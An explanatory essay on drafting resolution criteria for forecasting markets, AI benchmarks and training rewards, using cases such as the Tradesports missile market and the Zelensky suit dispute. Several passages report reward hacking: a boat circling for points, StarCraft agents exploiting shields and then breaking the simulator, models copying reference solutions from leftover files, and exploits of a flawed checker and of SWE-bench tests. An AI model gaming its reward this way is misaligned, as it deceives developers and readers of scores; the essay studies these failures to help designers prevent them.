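# Writing Resolution Criteria for Forecasts, AI Evaluations and Training Rewards

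## What resolution criteria are and how they fail

Resolution criteria are written rules for deciding whether a case counts as a yes. The term comes from forecasting, where people assign probabilities to future events and someone must later judge whether they happened. AI research depends on the same kind of rules. A benchmark, which is a set of tasks for comparing AI systems, needs a rule for when a system has solved a task. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, needs a rule for which attempts earn a reward.

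Each rule stands in for an intended question, which is what its author wanted to know or bring about. The resolver, which may be a person, a committee, a vote or a program, has only the rule's wording or code to go by and applies it to cases the author never imagined. Sooner or later, the rule gives a different answer from the one the author intended. People with money at stake look for such cases, and training methods lead models to them even when nobody is looking.

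### A forecast, a coding test and a reward

Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021) describes a market that the exchange Tradesports ran on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The criterion required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a test missile had left North Korean airspace. That confirmation was the resolution source, meaning the record that decides the outcome.

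Prediction markets sell contracts on both answers to a question. A "Yes" contract typically pays $1 if the question resolves yes and nothing if it resolves no, and a "No" contract does the reverse. Someone who buys Yes at $0.60 will gain 40 cents or lose 60, and breaks even on average if the chance of a yes is 60%. This is why people commonly read a contract's price as a probability, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The resolution criterion determines the payout. Polymarket, a prediction market, tells its users that a market's title describes the question but the rules define how it resolves.

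SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real programming problems, gives an AI system a body of code and a bug report, and asks for a change that fixes the bug. It grades the change with unit tests, which are short programs that each run one piece of code on a known input and check the result. In one task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the test checks that the function now returns the right formula for it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the change must pass both the tests that failed before the original programmers' repair and the tests that already passed. The tests are hidden from the system while it works.

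*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward used to train a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A program checked the model's final answers against known ones, and the reward placed no constraint on the reasoning before the answer apart from its format. The model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

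*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes how that training uses the score. The model produces several answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each a 1 or a 0. The training procedure subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation to get a weight for each answer. It then adjusts the model so that answers with positive weights become more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If two answers out of eight score 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each of the two gets a weight of about +1.73 and each of the other six about −0.58. The calculation uses only the checker's scores, so training makes a high-scoring answer more likely even if that answer isn't what the designer wanted.

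Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often score the work with a judging model, a language model that reads it, usually alongside a rubric. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a forecasting system this way because real events take weeks or months to resolve, and rewarding outcomes gives a lucky guess as much credit as a sound one. Their judging model scored each stretch of the system's research under five headings, with three criteria per heading and 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion. The reward was the average score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, unless the judging model found a grave fault such as an invented fact, in which case the reward was −1. A scale like this is finer than yes or no, but each point on it still depends on whether some written condition holds.

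### Where the rule and the intention part

A resolution criterion works when it accepts the cases its author meant to count and rejects the others. It can fail by producing a false yes, where a case satisfies the criterion although the intended outcome did not happen, or a false no, where the intended outcome happened but the criterion rejects it. It can also be ambiguous, meaning that it gives no answer for some cases.

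| | Criterion accepts | Criterion rejects | Criterion leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author meant it to count | correct yes | false no | ambiguity |
| Author did not mean it to count | false yes | correct no | ambiguity |

A well-known false yes in reinforcement learning comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour. Researchers used the in-game score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect success in the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The criterion was clear and the program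 applied it correctly, but the criterion had a loophole, a way to meet it without doing what its author intended.

The North Korean market produced a false no. The missile flew, but the Department of Defense declined to confirm it because it treated the details as intelligence matters, and Tradesports settled the market as no. SWE-bench also produced a false no, in a task based on a bug report that the scikit-learn library ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words the original programmers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system could not see. A system that only made the setting work would have failed. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to pass.

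Closing one gap can create the other. If Tradesports had accepted any credible news report, the missile market would have resolved as its author meant, but a mistaken report could then have made it resolve yes when the event hadn't happened.

Gil's example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. When the date came, one candidate was a company's test kitchen that had at first given its food away. It was unclear whether the kitchen counted as a restaurant or whether it "regularly sold" anything. The bettors had to appoint an arbiter, who was still uncertain after making the decision. Gil accepts some ambiguity when an author cannot find wording that is both exact and faithful to what they mean to ask, because it lets a trusted arbiter follow the spirit of the question.

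A program allows no such latitude. The scikit-learn report left it unclear whether the library's behaviour was a bug or a design choice, but the tests return pass or fail regardless. Ambiguity in the task then appears in the score as a false yes or a false no, which nobody can distinguish from any other result.

All these labels depend on the intended question, which authors do not always settle. Gupta and Joshi, who call the two errors false positives and false negatives, point out that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a success if the designer wanted correct answers but a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. Forecasting studies differ on which to reward. Chai and colleagues reward the reasoning and exclude the outcome. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, base the reward on the outcome. They gave a model 2,113 resolved Polymarket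 questions with their resolution criteria and rewarded it with 1 − (p − y)², where p is the model's probability and y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error.

Their design also uses one criterion in two settings, to resolve a market and to set a training reward. A model that answers 0.9 earns 0.99 if the market resolves yes and 0.19 if it resolves no. Suppose the market wrongly resolves no, as the missile market did. The model forecast the real event well, but the reward pushes it away from that forecast just as strongly as if it had been wrong.

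### What pressure does to a loophole

Someone asked about the missile in a survey, with no money at stake, will think about missiles and overlook the clause on confirmation. The Tradesports traders seem to have done much the same even with money at stake. In Gil's reading, they traded as if confirmation would follow any launch, so the price still carried information about the launch, and the traders lost money when the Department did not confirm it. Had they foreseen the Department's silence, the price would have fallen and reflected the Pentagon's press policy instead. Money gives traders a reason to consider whether a launch will be confirmed, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that they will do so in time.

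People can also profit by changing the outcome. One Polymarket question asked how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a given week. The criterion subtracted the number of tweets on his account at the start of the week from the number at the end, so every deletion lowered the count. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during his live video stream and offered more if he deleted tweets, and he deleted a great many. According to the account Gil quotes, several people made over $10,000 and at least one lost $15,000.

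This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The tweet count was a reasonable guide to a man's posting habits until people could profit from changing it. In 2021 Gil thought such interference was uncommon but expected more of it as the stakes rose. The stakes have risen since then. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), put the 2025 trading volume on the prediction markets it registers at more than $25 billion.

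A system can learn to exploit a gap between its reward and the goal without anyone intending it to. Its attempts vary at random, some happen to earn reward without serving the goal, and the training update makes those more frequent. Designers often know that their reward is only a measurable proxy for the goal. In the dungeon game NetHack, full wins are so rare that a system rewarded only for winning learns nothing, so researchers commonly reward the game score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring systems at a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made no progress toward winning. Researchers call this reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition, under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward.

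Whether a rule's errors follow a pattern matters more than how often it errs. In one of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of a model's training questions. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from under 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Errors scattered like this don't favour any particular behaviour, so they give the training update little to strengthen. In another study, on arithmetic tasks, researchers planted a checker error that gave credit to wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the planted error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. But the mechanism follows from how the update is calculated,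 and there is no obvious reason it would be limited to one family.

Selecting attempts by reward also makes a loophole more common among the attempts that training reinforces. *Maco-RL* (2026), an account of training on mixed tasks, describes models that recovered the reference solution from files left in the working environment. On one set of coding tasks in an early run, this happened in roughly one in eight of all attempts, but in more than two in five of the attempts that earned a reward.

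### Who gains, how often they can try, and what the author can still change

A wrong resolution in a prediction market, whether a false yes or a false no, pays one side at the other's expense, so the losing traders have every reason to complain. Nobody has the same incentive to challenge an inflated benchmark score. The developer gains from it, and the readers it misleads seldom see the runs behind it. A score can mislead even if nobody cheats. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which audited 2,385 runs, argues that a score supports a claim about an ability only if success requires that ability. A permitted web search that turns up a published solution breaks this condition. When the error is in a training reward, nobody profits, because the developer pays for the computing and gets a model that is good at the wrong thing.

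The settings also differ in how many attempts they allow. A market question resolves once, no matter how many traders have studied its wording. A benchmark allows one attempt at a task, or a few, and even a few help an attack succeed. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on the revised SWE-bench that got a known-wrong repair past the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks with a single try and on 28.5% with repeated tries. Training involves far more attempts. The modest run by Afifi and colleagues took 33 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight attempts per question, for a total of 16,896 attempts. A loophole that a model finds once in a thousand attempts would appear about 17 times in such a run, but more likely than not it wouldn't appear in a single pass over a benchmark of 500 tasks.

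A resolution rule is hardest to correct when people have already staked money on its wording. Polymarket may add context to a market's rules after trading begins, but may not change the question's fundamental intent. A platform can also annul, or cancel, a question, though Gil warns that the prospect of annulment discourages forecasters from taking part. A benchmark can be corrected by publishing a new version, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it released 500 SWE-bench tasks that professional developers had checked. Scores on the old and new versions can't be compared directly, since GPT-4o's best published score went from 16% on the old set to 33.2% on the new one.

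A developer can change a training reward at any time without asking anyone, but it is hard to notice when a change is needed, because a model's score rises when it exploits a loophole. Changing the reward also does not undo what the model has already learned from it, and the first fix may not be enough. Researchers who trained teams of agents to fight battles in the game StarCraft II rewarded damage to the enemy, including damage to shields that grow back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then hit them again. Dharna and colleagues report that after the researchers patched this, the agents went on to break the simulator itself.

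## Choosing what will stand for the intended question

Before drafting a criterion, authors can write down what they want to know or bring about and what decision the answer will inform. Doing so can avoid some later corrections. They can then pick a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the intended question.

The errors a question's author can tolerate depend on the decision the forecast will inform. Suppose a shipping insurer and a foreign ministry both start by asking whether an incident in the South China Sea, where several countries have competing claims, will kill anyone by the end of the year. If a warship accidentally runs over a fishing boat and kills someone, the question resolves yes. That is correct for the insurer, which pays for accidents too, but a false yes for the ministry, which wanted to know whether the dispute was turning violent.

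People who need a forecast often leave writing the question to someone else. Gil compares this to delegating work to an employee or contractor, who can do only what the asker manages to explain. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the officials who will use a forecast, such as National Security Council staff, help write the questions.

Writing down the intention also reveals requirements that seemed too obvious to mention. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a designer who wants an AI system to get coffee. This is at least two tasks, getting the coffee and avoiding harm to anyone in the break room, though the designer thinks of it as one.

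The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, broke large questions into smaller ones. As CSET's *future indices* explains, its researchers described three ways US–China tensions and the AI industry might develop over five years. They broke each scenario into near-term predictors and chose one or more metrics for each predictor. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), the metrics included the level of US–China trade and the size of Defense Department grants for AI. Each step made the questions easier to forecast and resolve, but moved them further from what policymakers wanted to know.

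The gap between a proxy and the intended question matters less when the two almost always give the same answer. Gil sees little harm in using credible media reports to resolve a question about a presidential election, because the reports almost always match the result. He is less confident about proxies that must stay reliable for a long time, because an organisation whose reports are a good guide today may change its methods or leadership before the question resolves.

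### The clairvoyance test

Question writers commonly check a draft with the clairvoyance test, an idea from decision analysis that forecasters associate with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the forecasting site Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the criterion was met. The clairvoyant knows every fact but makes no judgements, so a question fails if any word in it needs interpreting.

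"Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" is too ambiguous to resolve reliably because governments now seldom declare war and may call their campaigns "special military operations". "Will the US decline as a world power?" is also too ambiguous. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several questions that have clear answers, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050, and whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency.

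A clairvoyant could answer the GDP question, but the answer might be poor evidence about American power. The US could lose first place because another country's economy grew faster, yet keep its alliances and army. The test only checks whether the criterion gives a definite answer, so the question writer has to judge separately whether that answer is worth having. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers care about the stability of the eurozone, but tournament questions can only cover things such as Spanish bond yields, which taken alone reveal "not very much" about it. He said critics might compare this approach to a drunk looking for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

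The test also doesn't show which question forecasters will think they are answering. Tetlock co-led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. One question was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find evidence of polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views read this as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The best forecasters considered other ways polonium could have got into his body and gave a higher probability. Investigators did find evidence of polonium. The criterion was clear, but an average of all the forecasts would have mixed answers to two questions.

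### Clear questions that go wrong

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide from the forecasting group Parallel Forecast, lists six ways a question can fail to capture what its author was unsure about. The clairvoyance test catches two of them. One is ambiguous wording, such as "AGI", and the other is underspecification, where the criterion doesn't cover some possible outcome. The guide's example of underspecification is a question that resolves yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. An article might find that it makes fewer errors in a few domains and more in most others. The remaining four can occur in questions that pass the test.

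**Spurious resolutions.** The fishing boat example comes from this guide, which adapted it from a Good Judgment Project question on whether an incident in the South China Sea would cause loss of life by 2018. The guide's second example asks whether a government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024. This question could resolve yes if the US government took over Ford to rescue car manufacturing, because Ford has a division that researches self-driving cars. In both examples, the proxy includes events unrelated to the reason for asking. An author can look for such events by listing the easiest or most boring ways to get a yes.

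A question has a **trivial pathway** when its answer depends on something other than what its author wanted to learn about. One of the guide's examples is a question about when an AI system without hard-coded knowledge will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. Its author presumably wanted to know how fast AI was improving at the difficult parts of the game, such as predicting how objects fall. But few researchers were entering the yearly competition, and performance had declined, so the date depended mostly on whether anyone with enough money and skill would work on it. A question about how much practice the best system for the game Dota 2 would need in 2020 had the same flaw, because the answer depended on whether OpenAI chose to build a new system.

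The probability that a system succeeds by a given date is roughly the probability that a serious team tries, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds if it tries. If an attempt is 10% likely and success given an attempt is 80% likely, the forecast is 8%. Swapping the two probabilities also gives 8%, so a reader of the forecast cannot tell an easy, neglected problem from a hard, popular one. The question's author can ask about the attempt and the success separately, or make the question conditional on a serious attempt. If nobody tries, though, forecasters will have spent their time on a conditional question that never resolves.

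**Badly chosen thresholds.** A threshold should fall where the answer is uncertain. The guide uses the example of global investment in AI research and development in 2020. Nobody doubted that it would stay below $100 trillion, so a better question would ask about values between roughly $30 billion and $100 billion. The guide also warns about asking when AI could do 100% of jobs. A few odd jobs, such as "underwater basket weaving", might be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons, so the date for 100% could be very different from the date for 99.999%.

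A threshold is useful only if its outcome is uncertain and bears on the intended question. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, compare two possible warning signs of nuclear extinction. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk, but they put its probability below 0.001%, so asking about it will almost certainly produce an uninformative no. Naval skirmishes that kill a few people are much more likely, at perhaps 1% to 10%, but barely change the long-run risk. They advise looking for questions between these extremes.

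Training rewards also need well-placed thresholds. If all eight answers to a problem pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the group's average, so every answer gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

**Questions where honesty lowers the reward.** The guide's example is "Will the world end in 2024?" Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a reward of 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². This is highest when p equals q, so forecasters normally do best by reporting what they believe. But a forecaster can't collect a reward if the world ends, so only the outcomes in which it survives count, and there the reward is 1 − p². Someone who believes the chance is 10% gets 0.99 by reporting 10% and 0.9999 by reporting 1%, the lowest forecast some platforms accept.

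Karger and colleagues propose rewarding such forecasts earlier by splitting skilled forecasters into separate teams and asking each team to predict the other's median judgement. These predictions can be scored for accuracy within days, while someone is still around to collect the reward. Karger and colleagues acknowledge, however, that teams can agree because they share a misconception.

Incentives outside the scoring rule can also distort a forecast. At Tetlock's class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that an analyst who says 95% and is right does fine, while one who says 100% and is right becomes the person everyone consults. The Brier score does little to discourage this exaggeration. Someone who believes 95% expects a reward of 0.9525 for saying so and 0.95 for claiming certainty. A small gain in reputation would outweigh that difference of 0.0025.

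### A tight rule or a trusted resolver

An author who fears a false yes can add conditions until hardly any false yeses are possible, or can leave some room for judgement and trust a resolver to reject the fishing boat. Gil describes this as a trade-off. With a tight criterion, forecasters can work out from the text what will count, so the resolver can't surprise or cheat them. More people will then take part, which also helps the author. But a resolver with no room for judgement must apply the wording even when it departs from what the author meant, so Gil accepts some ambiguity if a trusted resolver will decide.

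Relying on a resolver's judgment makes a question less predictable, because forecasters have to predict a person's decision as well as the event. Those who dislike the extra uncertainty, or find it dull, may stay away. A corrupt resolver could also bet on the question and then decide it in their own favour. In 2021 Gil did not consider this a big problem, because he expected forecasters to leave platforms with corrupt resolvers.

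He adds that these drawbacks are significant only when the resolver's decision is hard to predict. The Tradesports traders could easily have predicted a trusted resolver's decision on whether North Korea had launched a missile, so discretion would have done them almost no harm. The decision in the cultured-meat bet was much harder to predict. An author can reduce the drawbacks of discretion by explaining the question's intention well, which makes the resolver's decision easier to predict.

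Legal scholars have long studied a similar choice, between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the lawmaker settles its content in advance. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what speed was unreasonable after the driver has acted. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more for people to interpret before they act and for courts to apply afterwards.

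A rule is worth writing when people will use it often. If a rule takes 20 hours longer to draft than a standard, but the standard takes 15 minutes longer to apply each time, the rule saves time overall after 80 uses. A forecast question resolves only once, but every forecaster has to interpret it, so a careful rule is worth drafting for a question with a thousand forecasters. The case for a rule is even stronger for a training reward, because a single run can apply it to thousands of attempts. A standard makes more sense for a private bet between two friends, or for cases so rare that drafting a rule for each would take more time than it saved.

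Kaplow also argues that when people can easily work out how a rule applies to them, their behaviour is more likely to reflect that rule than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. This helps a lawmaker who has written a good rule, but if the rule has a loophole, people can also see exactly what they can get away with.

He separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. People writing resolution criteria can easily confuse the two. A short rule such as "any death in the South China Sea" produces false yeses because it is crude. A more detailed rule would produce fewer and still leave the resolver nothing to decide. But even a long criterion can leave the decision to the resolver if it depends on a word like "significant".

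Kaplow's comparison assumes that a lawmaker could write the rule if it were worth the cost. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the economics of contracts, where writing it is often impossible. Their ideal is a complete contract, which would set a reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall short because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts at a reasonable cost. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but the parties presumably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for peas that were rotten. Designers of training rewards face similar limits, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

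According to this literature, a precise term is better when the parties can foresee a circumstance, describe it unambiguously and prove to whoever enforces the contract that it occurred. A deliberate gap is better when they expect to know more later. They can then renegotiate, or let a third party with better information fill the gap. Renegotiation suits training rewards, which the developer controls, but traders on opposite sides of a contract are unlikely to agree on a revision, so a market needs a third party.

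Sometimes the best choice is to reward the measurable thing less, or not at all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this reasoning from work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on jobs with several tasks. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. The designer of a self-driving car may do better to reward speed less than they easily could, so that a weaker and less reliable signal about cooperating with other drivers still affects how the car drives.

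Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain that people manage with incomplete instructions because law and custom supply the missing terms. In their example, a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it she could lose money, her job or her reputation, or feel guilty. A robot with the same reward, trained in a room without a vase, will ignore the one in its path.

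Adding a penalty for broken vases would fix only that case. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, a broken vase doesn't matter, unless perhaps it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult norms outside their reward, as the worker does. They offer no experiment to support this, but the example does show that a resolver with discretion to depart from the wording also needs to know its purpose.

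### Ways to keep the purpose in the question

An author who has written down the intended question can build it into the criterion in several ways. The table gives an example of each, using the foreign ministry's question about the South China Sea.

| Method | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Several proxies | Separate questions on deaths from hostile action, warning shots between naval ships, and military spending |
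| Purpose clause | "This question is meant to track violence between states. Read unclear terms in that light." |
| Listed examples | "A sailor killed by gunfire from another country's ship counts. A fisherman killed in an accidental collision does not." |
| Precise rule with limited discretion | "Resolves yes if the named source reports a death from deliberate force. If the source leaves it unclear whether the force was deliberate, the named panel decides that point only." |

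**Several proxies asked together** have the most developed theory behind them. To judge whether China will become more aggressive, for example, Tetlock would ask about fishing rights, drone sales, defence spending and clashes with Japan around disputed islands, among other things. Each answer gives a little information, and together they should shift the debate. At the same class, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a country might do several of these things for unrelated reasons and still not act aggressively when it mattered. Tetlock conceded the point and claimed only that the answers would raise or lower the probability.

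People can work out how far an event should shift their beliefs if they commit to an interpretation in advance. Tetlock suggests asking how likely each event would be under each side's view. Suppose a clash is 30% likely on the pessimistic view of China and 10% likely on the optimistic one. If it happens, the odds in favour of the pessimistic view should triple, so someone who started at 50% should move to 75%. A second, independent event with the same ratio would take them to 90%. But if the second event always follows from the first, it adds no evidence. This is why Karger and colleagues look for questions that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another.

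They also propose a score for choosing questions before anyone knows the answers. Skilled forecasters estimate the probability of a later outcome X twice, first assuming that an earlier event A happens and then assuming that it does not. The score is

|mean p(X given A) − mean p(X given not A)| ÷ (ε + average standard deviation),

where the standard deviation measures how much the forecasters disagree within each case, and ε is a small constant. In their illustration, the chance that annual world economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045 is 45% if AI scores above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and 10% if it does not. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in each case, the score would be about 3.5. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series leaves the growth forecast at 15% either way, so that question scores zero. The score can rule out irrelevant questions,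 but it depends on the forecasters' beliefs about how the world works, and a mistaken theory that they all shared would also score well.

Gil warns that forecasters may skip many of the questions in a bundle, or care less about the ones whose link to the main question is hard to see. Someone also has to decide what each answer means for the main question. Metaculus has experimented with combining forecasts on a set of questions into a single number between −100 and 100. Hickman (2025), in *Announcing Indexes*, presents this as a way to address vague questions such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030. A single number can hide disagreement about whether a proxy makes the outcome more or less likely. When CSET studied the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, nearly half of the experts in the group that expected it to improve thought a stronger US technology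 sector would help, while none of the experts in the other group did.

When a bundle of proxies must produce a single yes or no, the rule for combining them determines which errors become more common. Suppose there are five proxies, and each independently has a 5% false-no rate and a 5% false-yes rate. If the criterion requires a yes from all five, it will reject about 23% of cases that deserve a yes. If it requires only one, it will almost never reject such a case, but it will accept about 23% of cases that deserve a no. A reward that averages the five avoids both extremes, but a model can then raise its score by working on whichever proxy is easiest to exploit.

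Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a different kind of bundle for rewards, which includes the wider results the task is meant to serve. A system that tags photographs on a social network might also earn reward for the size of the network and lose it for bad publicity. An offensive tag would then reduce the system's reward even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But these results depend on many things besides photo tags, so the signal about any one tag would be very weak.

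**A purpose clause** takes much less work to write and is often only a sentence or two. Metaculus already asks authors to explain in a background section why a question is interesting or important. Moving that explanation into the criterion lets the resolver consult it when a case is unclear, much as the worker with the boxes relies on custom. It also makes the resolver's decisions easier to predict, which by Gil's reasoning reduces the drawbacks of discretion.

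The clause has to state whether the purpose or the wording prevails when they conflict. If the purpose prevails, a trader who relied on the exact wording can lose money on a case that seemed settled. If the wording prevails, the clause helps only with ambiguity and would not have stopped the fishing boat from counting under the original criterion. The purpose can also be vague or mixed. For example, "violence between states" leaves open whether a coastguard ramming a foreign fishing boat on purpose should count. A purpose clause also has no effect on a unit test, which can't read it, while a judging model can read it but may misinterpret it.

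**Listed examples** are more definite. Metaculus recommends them to make instructions concrete and advises authors to decide plausible edge cases in advance. They are most useful for likely cases that the author knows how to decide but finds hard to capture in a general definition. For example, it is easier to write that an accidental collision doesn't count than to define "hostile" so that every reader excludes accidental collisions.

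Each example takes time to write, and a long list can mislead people about the cases it omits. If the list includes gunfire and missiles but not ramming, one reader will assume that the author meant to exclude deaths from ramming, and another that ramming is similar enough to count. The author can reduce this problem by stating that the examples are illustrative and giving the reason for each decision, which readers can then apply to new cases. The list also shows anyone looking for a loophole which cases the author has already considered.

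**A precise rule backed by limited discretion** keeps most cases predictable and leaves to judgement only what the author could not settle in advance. The discretion should be narrow enough that forecasters know which facts the resolver may consider. Otherwise, people who are losing will argue that their case is unclear, and the dispute will be about whether the resolver has the power to decide instead of what happened.

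Tetlock described a version for questions whose terms can't be precisely defined. Forecasters would predict whether a panel of experts on Russia would judge, at the end of 2016, that the country had become more aggressive than in 2015. Nobody has to define "aggressive", and the question still passes the clairvoyance test because a clairvoyant could report the panel's verdict. Tetlock compared it to a beauty contest in which people predict what others will think, and he expected the verdict to be obvious in many cases. When it isn't, the forecast is partly about the panel's members.

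Judgement also takes staff time. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers them important enough. The number of cases makes this problem worse in training. If Afifi and colleagues had sent one in a hundred attempts from their run to a person, they would have needed about 169 reviews, and the reviewers would have seen only the cases that an automatic rule had flagged as doubtful. That rule may classify an attempt that exploits a loophole as an ordinary success.

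## Defining terms, deadlines and exceptions

Once an author has chosen a proxy, the next job is to word it so that forecasters and the resolver read it the same way. The work is dull, but it settles arguments before anyone has money on the answer. A workable order is:

1. Define each word that the outcome depends on, usually a noun and a verb.
2. Fix the unit and how to count it.
3. Fix the deadline and its time zone, and say whether the event, the report of it or both must come before the deadline.
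4. List the likely borderline cases and say how each resolves, including what happens if nobody can establish the facts.
5. Write the headline last, and check that someone who reads nothing else would expect the same outcome.

Units are ambiguous when the same thing can be counted in two ways, as with Soulja Boy's tweets. A question about whether a company will sell Bitcoin has the same problem. If the company sells 100 coins and buys 200 in the same month, it has made a sale, but its holdings have grown.

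Deadlines need a time zone because a date ends at different moments in different places. When it is 3 a.m. on 1 March in Tehran, it is 6:30 p.m. on 28 February in New York. An event in Iran at that moment meets a "before March 1" deadline in New York time but misses it in Tehran time.

Kalshi, a prediction market registered with the CFTC, covers borderline cases in detail in its contract terms for departures from the US cabinet. The terms list the posts that count, exclude acting roles, and include a rule for several people announcing their departures together. In that case, the market resolves yes for whoever leaves first or, if they leave at the same time, for the person whose surname comes first alphabetically. The tie-break is arbitrary, but traders can read it in advance. The law firm Steptoe gives the example of American football's Most Valuable Player award in 2003, which Peyton Manning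 and Steve McNair shared. A market on who would win it would have needed a rule for two winners.

### An undefined noun: Zelensky's suit

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wore military-style clothes in public after Russia's full-scale invasion. When a reporter at the White House asked in February 2025 why he wasn't wearing a suit, he said he would wear a "kostyum" once the war was over. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* says the Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit. In April, Polymarket opened a market on whether he would wear a suit before June, and a second market later extended the deadline to the end of June. The guide describes a Yes contract as in effect a bet on peace, because he had tied the suit to the end of the war. The contract traded at around 6 cents throughout April.

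Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the second market's rule. The market would resolve yes if Zelensky was "photographed or videotaped" wearing a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, Eastern Time. The pictures had to be authentic, and both taken and released within those dates. The rule named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the resolution source but did not define "suit".

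On 24 June, Zelensky attended the NATO summit in The Hague in a black blazer, matching trousers, a collared shirt and no tie. Most media outlets covering the event said he wore a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* lists the BBC and Reuters among them.

Traders who had bet on Yes relied on the source clause, and one told others on Discord that the criteria "ask if the media believes it is a suit". Traders who had bet on No replied that the jacket was more stylised than a normal suit jacket, and that voters had already rejected a similar outfit in May, when the first market resolved No. Polymarket Guide identifies that outfit as one Zelensky wore in Berlin on 28 May, while The Defiant places it at a meeting in Rome.

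Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, whose votes count in proportion to the tokens they stake. They voted three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the shares:

| Dispute | No suit yet | No | Yes | Unknown or 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | – | 7.26% | – |
| 30 June | 93.76% | 0.24% | 6.00% | – |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 93.25% | 5.44% | 0.02% |

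The market resolved no on 8 July, after $242 million in trading. DL News had counted $14 million when it first reported the dispute, and The Defiant counted $58 million a little later, so roughly three quarters of the trading came after the second count. By then people knew what Zelensky had worn, and they were mostly betting on how token holders would read the rule. They expected a no, and yes contracts never traded above 20 cents toward the end.

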